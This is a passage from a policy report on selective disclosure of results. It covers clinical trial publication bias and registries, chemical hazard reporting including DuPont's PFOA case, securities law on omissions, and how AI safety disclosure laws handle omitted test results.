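*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. Turner and colleagues found no publication for 23 of the trials (31%).

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
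|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged that 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had succeeded.

Assuming that an unpublished antidepressant trial had a bad result would have been correct for 22 of 23 trials. But the unpublished results were not as bad as they could have been, because the drugs still did better than placebo on average. A drug's effect size is the difference between the drug and a placebo in standard deviations. By the FDA's figures, the effect size averaged 0.37 in the published trials, 0.15 in the unpublished ones and 0.31 overall. The journal articles reported an average of 0.41, which is 32% higher than the FDA's overall figure. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

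About 0.06 of the 0.10 exaggeration therefore came from missing trials, and the other 0.04 from articles that overstated the results of the trials they reported. The unpublished trials included 27% of the patients, so a reader who assumed zero benefit for all of them would have estimated the overall effect at about 0.27, which is too low but closer to the truth than the journals' estimate.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors (the companies or institutions in charge of a trial) or journals were responsible for trials going unpublished. Some sponsors may never have written up their failed trials, while others may have submitted articles that editors rejected. Punishing sponsors for every unpublished trial would have been unfair to those that had submitted articles.

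### The rules from 2005 to 2017

Journal editors acted first. In September 2004, *Clinical Trial Registration*, a statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a free public registry. For trials that started enrolling after July 1, 2005, researchers had to register by the time the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005. The entry had to state the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works).

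The editors could not fine anyone, but a sponsor that hoped to publish a success in a leading journal had to register the trial before knowing the result. If the trial failed, the public already knew that it existed. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

Some companies registered trials but revealed little about them. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that some entries gave the drug's name as "investigational drug". The editors responded by requiring 20 items and treating both blanks and uninformative answers as inadequate.

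Registration showed that a trial existed but did not oblige anyone to report its result. The US Congress added that duty in 2007. Sponsors of trials covered by the law must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's registry, within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. Sponsors who failed to do so could be fined up to $10,000 a day. Because they submit results directly to the registry, sponsors cannot blame missing results on rejection by a journal.

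For the next ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these disagreements by tying the law's scope to specific items in the registry, so that outsiders could work out which results were due. Sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their entries. If a sponsor enters the wrong date and its trial appears overdue, the law treats the trial as overdue.

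The European Union similarly requires sponsors of drug trials conducted in Europe since 2004 to post results on a European register within 12 months of completion. It leaves penalties to its member states.

These duties do not cover every registered study. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the US law does not apply to most of them, including observational studies and the earliest-phase drug trials. In October 2020, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 completed trials without results on the registry. It identified only four that US law required the universities to report. The true number was probably higher, because a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials.

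### How many sponsors complied?

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and late for 964, for a total of 63.8%. They had reported nothing for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. In Europe, a 2018 study by some of the same researchers found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the trials whose results were due.

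The FDA (2026) announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36.2% in 2019. But the law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not say which years it examined, so the two figures may cover different kinds of trials.

Many of the missing results are probably due to a lack of staff or experience. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many registered trials did far better at reporting on time than those with few. After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times as high as those of universities and other nonprofit sponsors, even though companies have the most money at stake. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with only 31.4% reported on time. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable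 results, but these findings suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

Companies and other sponsors both submitted many results just before their deadlines, and companies did so more often. But among overdue trials, those run by companies were more likely than others to remain unreported. One possible reason is that a well-organised company that misses a deadline is more likely than other sponsors to have done so deliberately. DeVito and colleagues did not examine what the trials had found, so they could not test this.

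A trial without results on the registry may have results elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in a registry, but researchers had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81% within five years. Someone who checked only the registry would have recorded about a third of the trials as unreported although their results were public.

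### What the FDA has done about it

The FDA begins with a private warning called a pre-notice and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the sponsor still hasn't submitted the results, the FDA can publish a notice of noncompliance and give the sponsor another 30 days. After that, it may seek a fine. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gives the maximum as $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day of delay. The government can also take action over a sponsor's grants or go to court, according to an FDA presentation.

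The FDA has rarely gone beyond warnings. It told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance and would focus on riskier trials and repeat offenders. The researchers estimated that strict enforcement could have produced more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, and they found no public record of any enforcement.

The FDA issued its first public notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In July 2026 its official list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, named eight companies, institutions and doctors and recorded no fines. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). That makes at least ten public notices in five and a half years.

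The FDA has begun sending far more reminders. On March 30, 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack the required results or had not completed the registry's quality checks. These messages asked recipients to comply voluntarily and came before any formal step towards a fine.

A year's delay could cost a sponsor about $3.65 million in fines. But the ten public notices amount to about one for every 300 trials in the March mailing, and the official list in July showed no fines. In terms of the economic models of disclosure, the expected fine was therefore close to zero, even though anyone could detect the violation by looking at the registry.

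Most of the process is also private. UAEM, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices, arguing that publicity might make enforcement more effective. The FDA (2024) replied that it took enforcement seriously, but in July 2026 its public list still included only the later notices. European regulators may be getting stricter. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has started enforcement measures, which campaigners called unexpectedly swift.

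### Did the published results become more honest?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the first antidepressant study fourteen years later, using 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately published all 15 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results stated plainly, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

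Six of the remaining eight trials had not appeared in any journal. The other two had appeared in one article that combined their data. That article used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who had dropped out, and the combined result became statistically significant. The article reported the separate, nonsignificant results on the fifth page of its results section.

The list of trials in the follow-up also suggests that registration helped. Of the 30 trials, 22 have a registry number, and all of those reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without a number did not. But five of those six were trials of one drug, vilazodone, so the difference could reflect the decisions of very few companies. Sponsors may also have registered the trials they already intended to publish.

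Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but they note that antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity. The newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made their results easier to publish. The study covered only whether the drugs worked. Reporting may not have improved as much for side effects, which are closer to the safety results that AI developers hold.

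Research on heart disease showed a larger change. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all the later trials but none of the earlier ones.

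Registration could have this effect by preventing researchers from choosing the primary outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, not far below the earlier rate.

But a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved a great deal, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two simpler explanations, since the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo and industry funding was unrelated to success. Large heart trials also take years, so some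 published soon after 2000 must have started before the registry existed. Registering them late would have done less to prevent researchers from switching outcomes.

Registration also works only if someone compares the entry with the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. The team checked whether each article reported the outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance, and accepted changes that the article declared. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added more than five new outcomes without saying they were new.

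The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. Some editors objected that a registry entry can be out of date or less detailed than the full trial plan, and that a mechanical comparison misses good reasons for a change. These are fair objections to counting every discrepancy as misconduct, but they are a weaker defence of the articles, because a sentence explaining the change would have satisfied the team.

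### Good results without hidden ones

An unusually successful set of results does not prove that someone has hidden the failures. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined drug trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. Companies usually test a drug in a moderately sized phase II trial before paying for a large phase III trial. Significant results were more common in phase III, which could indicate selective reporting.

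The researchers then linked the phase III trials to earlier trials of the same drugs. Companies were more likely to continue with a drug after a good phase II result. This explained almost all of the higher success rate in phase III for large companies, but only part of it for small ones. The number of phase III results from small companies also jumped just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some of these companies had withheld or adjusted results that narrowly missed it.

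A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 40 of 100 drugs work. Phase II trials give good results for 32 of those 40 and, by chance, for 12 of the 60 that don't work. If phase III trials succeed for 90% of working drugs and 5% of the rest, testing all 100 drugs in phase III would produce a success rate of 39%. Testing only the 44 with good phase II results would produce a rate of 67%, even if every result were reported.

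Adda and colleagues could analyse only the results that sponsors had posted, so they may have missed some concealment. Their finding is still a warning for AI evaluators, because a developer that abandons models with poor safety scores during development will release models with good ones. Evaluators need to know about the abandoned versions to judge whether the published score came from a sensible decision to abandon them or from repeated attempts at the same test.

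### What a registry makes visible

A registry lists the results that sponsors owe, with a name and a date for each. Before 2005, a doctor could not have noticed that an antidepressant trial was missing from the journals. Now anyone can look up who ran a trial and see that it finished 18 months ago and still has no results.

As in Dye's disclosure model, readers should view silence less favorably the surer they are that a result exists, and a registry entry for a completed trial makes them much surer. They can also distinguish a sponsor's failure to report from a journal's decision not to publish, because the sponsor could have posted the result itself.

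Other people can then do work that the regulator has neglected. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, tracks individual overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. It was still updating its data in November 2026. DeVito and colleagues also relied on the registry's list of due results to measure compliance.

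Publicity may be one reason most sponsors report results even though the FDA rarely threatens fines. Sponsors may also want to obey the law or worry that enforcement will become stricter. No one has separated the effects of these motives. But listing a study publicly is not enough by itself to ensure that its results are reported. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found results on the registry for only 47 of 842 completed studies of medical AI (5.6%). This figure does not measure the effect of the law, because many registered studies are not legally required to report results, and some of those may have been published in journals instead.

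Turner and colleagues favour a stronger arrangement called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result, so a disappointing result cannot affect the decision. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### How AI tests differ from clinical trials

AI developers rarely register their safety tests, so outsiders usually cannot tell which results are due. Anyone scoring missing results has to make their own list of tests, and a developer can reasonably reply that it never planned to run some of them. A clinical trial sponsor can't reasonably say this about a registered trial, because it wrote the registry entry itself.

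An AI safety test registry would also be easier to cheat than a clinical trial registry. A large clinical trial takes years, costs millions of dollars and needs hospitals, an ethics committee and hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret. An AI developer can run many safety tests in a few hours, so it could try a test before registering it. The registry would need to record the exact model version, the settings and the number of runs, and an auditor would have to check them.

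The one-year deadline would not suit AI either, because a developer may replace a model within months, and a safety result published after that would mostly come too late to help the model's users. A late result for a drug can still help most of the people who will take it, since drugs stay on the market for decades. For AI, it would make more sense to require results by the day of release.

Missing results are in one way easier to deal with in AI testing than in clinical trials, because AI tests are cheap and repeatable. Nobody could rerun the five missing vilazodone trials, which had enrolled about 2,000 patients, to find out what the company had left out. An outside tester with access to a model can often run a missing AI test within days, unless the test requires a version without safeguards.

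## What happened when companies were required or pressed to disclose hazards?

Sponsors of clinical trials must report results for trials on a public list, but American chemical companies must report a result only if it suggests danger. No public list shows which studies these companies have run, so when a company reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger, never looked or withheld what it found. Readers of an AI developer's system card usually have the same problem.

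### A duty to report bad news

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is for information the company knows EPA already has. In practice, "immediately" means within 15 working days, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). The period starts when any employee who can appreciate the information's significance obtains it, so a company can't avoid the duty by keeping a study from its managers.

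A company's duty to report a hazard doesn't depend on proof of harm. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. A company should tell EPA about a significant increase in tumours in an animal study even if the tumours are benign, and even if it believes that nobody will be exposed to the chemical.

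Some companies had been applying a stricter test for reporting. They did not report an alarming study if they judged their evidence as a whole to be reassuring. EPA rejected this approach for the most serious effects because assessing the risk was the agency's job. An AI developer could use similar reasoning to leave out a worrying test result because its other tests went well.

### A fixed price for late reports

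Companies complained that EPA's high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The maximum was $25,000 for each day a report was late, so a company that found a study it should have submitted a year earlier could in theory owe $9.1 million.

In February 1991 EPA offered a one-time deal. A company that joined would search its files, submit every reportable study, and pay $15,000 for each one involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other. No company would pay more than $1 million in total, and EPA would drop all other penalties for reporting those studies late. Ordinary penalties would still apply to any reportable study the company left out, and EPA warned it would pursue violations by companies that didn't join.

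The original terms required companies to agree that every study they submitted was a violation. EPA dropped this condition in April after hearing from the industry (*Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification*, 1991). It also agreed that if a company broke the rule again, all of its submissions would count as a single earlier violation. EPA extended the deadlines and promised a guide based on about 150 past reports.

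About 125 companies joined and submitted thousands of studies before the main phase ended in October 1992, according to the *Practitioner's Guide*. The journalist Dan Fagin gave a figure of more than 10,000 in an interview with Multinational Monitor, and Beyond Pesticides' *Unreasonable Risk* takes the same number from Fagin's book. If that number is right, the average company had about 80 unreported studies. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts all substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. If each study counted as one submission, this one programme may have produced close to half of them.

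The programme uncovered a great deal of missing evidence, but the total doesn't show how much of it was alarming. Companies paid $6,000 a study up to a cap of $1 million, which they reached with the 167th study, so any further studies cost them nothing. Even below the cap, paying $6,000 to submit a doubtful study was worthwhile if the company saw more than about one chance in 1,500 of being fined $9.1 million for leaving it out. EPA wrote that it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as their best strategy.

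EPA later made similar deals. After a 1998 complaint, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its other facilities under a deal that capped its total liability for the audit at $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would have led to a million-dollar case without the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. By the end of EPA's 1998 financial year, 450 companies had disclosed possible violations at 1,870 facilities under its general self-disclosure policy. EPA had granted relief to 164 of them, for facilities that had returned to compliance.

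The best evidence that moderate penalties can fill reporting gaps comes from nitrates, which factories must include in their annual reports on toxic releases. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes a campaign in which nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and pay about $1.4 million in total, or roughly $2,400 each. Nitrate reporting rose from 60% to 98%, and the new forms documented 420 million pounds of previously unreported nitrates. These percentages are more informative than a count of studies because they compare the reports received with the reports due. No comparable figure exists for section 8(e) because nobody knows how many reportable studies companies hold.

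### What DuPont left out

DuPont took part in the 1991 programme and settled its past violations under it in October 1996, but it still had not given EPA one of the most important results in its files.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus in humans. EPA learned of this in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, who had obtained the company's documents. The documents also showed that DuPont had known since the 1980s that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed.

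EPA filed complaints in 2004 and settled in December 2005. Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, set out the reasoning as EPA's head of enforcement. The penalty for withholding the 1981 result depended heavily on how a judge would interpret the law:

| How a judge might have counted | Maximum penalty for the 1981 result |
|---|---|
| Every day from 1981 to 2001, at the full daily rate | $183.8 million |
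| Only days within five years of the complaint, at the full rate | $16.6 million |
| Every day from 1981 to 2001, at one-thirtieth of the rate | $6.1 million |

The lower rate would have applied if EPA had failed to prove that the omission directly disrupted its work on serious risks. If DuPont had won on both the time limit and the rate, the maximum penalty would have been about $0.55 million. A strict reading of the time limit could have barred the claim entirely.

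DuPont paid $10.25 million for eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e), and promised another $6.25 million for research and school projects (EPA, 2005). The company settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*.

The fine was a record for EPA and more than ten times its largest previous section 8(e) settlement, but it was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 result alone. The delay also made it cheaper, because a company earning 8% a year needed to set aside only about $1.6 million in 1981 to pay $10.25 million in 2005. DuPont could not have been sure in 1981 that anyone would find out, so the expected cost of not reporting was even lower.

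The earlier amnesty also weakened EPA's case. It had originally covered pollution as well as toxicity studies, but companies raised so many questions about what pollution they had to report that EPA withdrew its guidance and postponed that part. DuPont later argued that EPA had waived enforcement for all pollution reports, and the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the agreements. EPA therefore limited its claim over the drinking water to the years before the 1996 settlement, and it might have recovered nothing at trial.

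During the settlement talks, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the information, but it concluded that DuPont should also have reported three rat studies from 1997, the year after the amnesty settlement.

Nakayama wrote that other companies' reporting had increased significantly since the first complaint, including of useful information the law did not require. This would be good evidence of deterrence if EPA had published the numbers, but Nakayama gave none and was asking an appeals board to approve the settlement at the time.

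An amnesty can bring in large numbers of old results when its terms are lenient and the alternative is much worse. But the companies searched their own files and decided what was reportable, so the programme worked best for results they were willing to disclose. A similar deal for AI developers would need a way to check for omissions, a precise scope and a firm end date. If developers expect another amnesty next year, they can safely hold back a bad result until then.

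### Reports that stayed inside the agency

Even when a company reports a hazard, the public may not see it. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*, EPA posted 481 substantial-risk reports in its public database in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From 2019 onwards it posted only one, although companies kept submitting them. A reader of the database could easily have concluded that companies had stopped finding problems or stopped reporting them.

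Companies can also ask EPA to keep parts of a report secret. EDF's *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025) quotes a finding that more than 25% of substantial-risk notices included confidentiality claims, and that 80% of those claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. So in at least one notice in five, the company tried to keep the public from learning which chemical was dangerous. DuPont claimed confidentiality for the identities of the chemicals in its three rat studies.

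### Half-truths and silence

Investors who lose money because a company hid a problem can sometimes sue it for fraud. In the United States, their chances depend on whether the company said something misleading or said nothing. The Supreme Court settled a disagreement among lower courts on this point in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

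Companies with publicly traded shares must describe known trends that are likely to affect their income. Moab, which sued Macquarie, argued that breaking this requirement was enough to support a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), a rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the rule prohibits false statements and half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

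Moab and the US government had also argued that investors know companies must disclose bad trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. This is the reverse of unraveling. If readers trust companies to obey a duty to report bad news, silence reassures them, and a company that breaks the duty gains more by staying silent. The Court rejected the argument because the rule requires an actual statement. It didn't decide how investors interpret silence.

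A company that says nothing still faces some legal risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can enforce its own disclosure requirements. Another law makes companies liable for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling securities to the public. But for many other documents, a private investor suing over an omission now has to show that it made a statement misleading.

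This gives a company a reason to avoid a subject altogether. Suppose an AI developer with publicly traded shares ran all the tests in the ten-test example and hid three bad results. If it told investors that its model had done well in safety testing, they could argue that this was a half-truth, but they would have no statement to challenge if it never mentioned safety testing. The developer's lawyers might therefore prefer no safety report to a selective one, even though readers would learn more from the selective one. An evaluator can counter this incentive by scoring complete silence at least as harshly as partial silence.

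### Disclosing just enough

Companies sometimes disclose more to avoid stricter rules. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two companies competing for an investor's money. Each chooses in advance how accurate its reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to perfectly reliable. A regulator may then impose a costly minimum standard.

When the investments are risky, the companies disclose just enough to make regulation not worth its cost. If regulation costs little, they may be able to prevent it only if one company discloses more than the other. This arrangement can fail because the company that discloses less benefits from its rival's disclosure, so each would prefer the other to disclose more. When the investments are less risky, one company may disclose everything, which can leave investors better off than regulation would.

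The cited history is mixed. In the early 1990s, companies disclosed more about their pollution liabilities when the SEC threatened to act, but not enough, and more rules followed in 1996. Hedge funds failed to head off regulation by becoming more transparent. Under the model, detailed system cards from one or two leading AI developers could reduce the pressure for a rule while others continue to publish very little.

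### How environmental raters score a blank

CDP, a nonprofit once called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies for environmental information on behalf of investors and large buyers. It grades those that answer from A to D- and gives an F to any company it asked that didn't provide enough information. CDP says the F does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship. This definition is more careful than that of the Future of Life Institute's F for risk assessment, which implies uncontrolled serious harm. But a reader who sees only the letters will still naturally assume that an F company pollutes more than a D company.

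Some commercial raters give a missing figure the lowest value, while others use an industry average. As with AI scorecards, this choice can reverse the ranking of two companies.

Replacing a missing score with the average of the companies that report rewards a company for hiding a low score, as an available-case score does. As companies with low scores stop reporting, the average rises, which gives companies with better scores a reason to stop too. This incentive is the opposite of the one that drives unraveling, though the process would probably end early because real companies have other reasons to report.

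Kotsantonis and Serafeim showed in *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data* (2019) that different methods of filling gaps in the data can produce large disagreements between ESG raters. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different things, and 6% to using different weights. The 56% includes the treatment of missing data along with many other choices, so the share due to missing data alone is unclear.

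Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in a 2022 paper, *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, perhaps because disclosure gives raters more material to interpret differently. If missing information were the main cause of disagreement, raters should agree more about these companies.

### What silence costs in the market

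In a 2014 paper, *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz estimated how investors value companies' carbon emissions and their silence about them. They studied large American companies in the S&P 500, using emissions figures that some had voluntarily given CDP for 2006 to 2008. Each additional thousand metric tons of emissions was associated with a $212,000 lower company value. Companies that disclosed their emissions had a median value about $2.3 billion higher than comparable companies that did not.

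Companies choose whether to disclose, so simply comparing those that do with those that don't would be misleading. Matsumura and colleagues corrected for this by modelling the decision to disclose and comparing companies with similar characteristics. But these methods may miss differences that researchers cannot fully observe, such as the quality of management. A well-managed company may be both more valuable and more willing to answer questionnaires.

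The size of the difference is a reason to doubt that nondisclosure caused all of it. The median disclosing company emitted 1.07 million tons, which at $212 a ton would lower its value by about $227 million. The apparent penalty for not disclosing was $2.3 billion, ten times as large. For emissions alone to explain it, investors would have to believe that a nondisclosing company emitted almost 11 million tons more than a similar company that disclosed. Some of the penalty could reflect general distrust of secretive companies, but differences between the companies that the correction missed seem at least as likely an explanation.

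Later research gives more reason for caution. *The Relevance to Investors of Greenhouse Gas Emission Disclosures* (Griffin, Lont and Sun, 2017) also found that investors value high emitters less, but put the discount at about $79 a ton. The discount was much the same for companies that reported to CDP and for those whose emissions investors had to estimate. Investors apparently filled the gap with other information.

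Estimates used to fill gaps can also create false patterns. In *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024), Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal re-examined evidence that companies with higher emissions earn higher stock returns. They found this relationship when they used emissions estimated by a data company, but not when they used emissions that companies had disclosed. The estimates closely followed financial measures such as sales, so the earlier studies had probably picked up the effects of those measures. Researchers who use AI safety scores could make the same mistake if a scorecard mixed estimated and reported results without labelling them.

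### Did companies behave differently?

The nitrate campaign led companies to report an additional 420 million pounds of pollution that had already occurred, so it didn't necessarily change what they released. To detect a change in conduct, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the new disclosures.

A 2013 British rule required listed companies to include greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Large industrial sites across Europe already had to report verified emissions under the EU's carbon trading system. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that companies covered by the British rule cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies.

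An American rule on mine safety had a comparable effect. From 2010, mine owners registered with the SEC had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Companies seem to have cared that the rule showed the records to investors who had probably not been looking for them.

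## What do AI laws and codes do about an omitted result?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some safety results. The state laws mostly let each developer choose which tests to promise, then penalise it for breaking that promise or omitting the results. The EU rules require more testing and fuller reports, but most of the detail goes to a regulator instead of the public.

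| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Omitting a result | Violation if the result comes from an assessment under the developer's own framework | Same as California | Same as California | Violation if the regulator doesn't get a relevant result |
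| Misleading statements | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as California | Same as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator |
| Deadline for results | Day of release | Day of release | Day of release | Day of release, with up to 15 working days' grace |
| Failing to test | Violation only if the framework promised the test | Same as California | Same as California | Violation, because the law requires testing |
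| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The developer's own plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments under that framework and of the results. They can put these summaries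 in a system card.

The developer in the ten-test example published seven results and left out three. Whether it broke the law would depend on its framework:

- If the framework promised all ten tests and the developer ran them, leaving out three results would probably be a violation.
- If the framework promised all ten and the developer ran only seven, it would have violated the law by not following its own framework.
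- If the framework promised only seven, the developer could lawfully skip the other three. It could probably also run them for its own purposes and say nothing.

Even in the first case, the developer might not have to publish ten scores, because the law requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be.

Developers can also word their promises so loosely that nobody can prove they broke them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three companies' frameworks on outside testing. Anthropic and Google promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Scorecards such as SaferAI's encourage firmer promises by giving less credit for tentative wording.

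SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like the securities rule in the Macquarie case, this ban covers what a company states, so a developer that never mentioned its three bad results might not break it.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, also prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in their safety documents, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bans only false or misleading statements, in the same words as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

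The remaining fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can be fined, takes in $1 million in less than a day. The laws leave open whether a court could count each missing result as a separate violation, which could raise the total. DuPont's potential penalty for one hidden study varied enormously for a similar reason. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

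All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A redacted score is much more useful to an evaluator than an unmarked gap because it shows that a result exists.

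### Fuller reports that the public may not see

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs therefore can't avoid assessing one of these risks by leaving it out of its framework.

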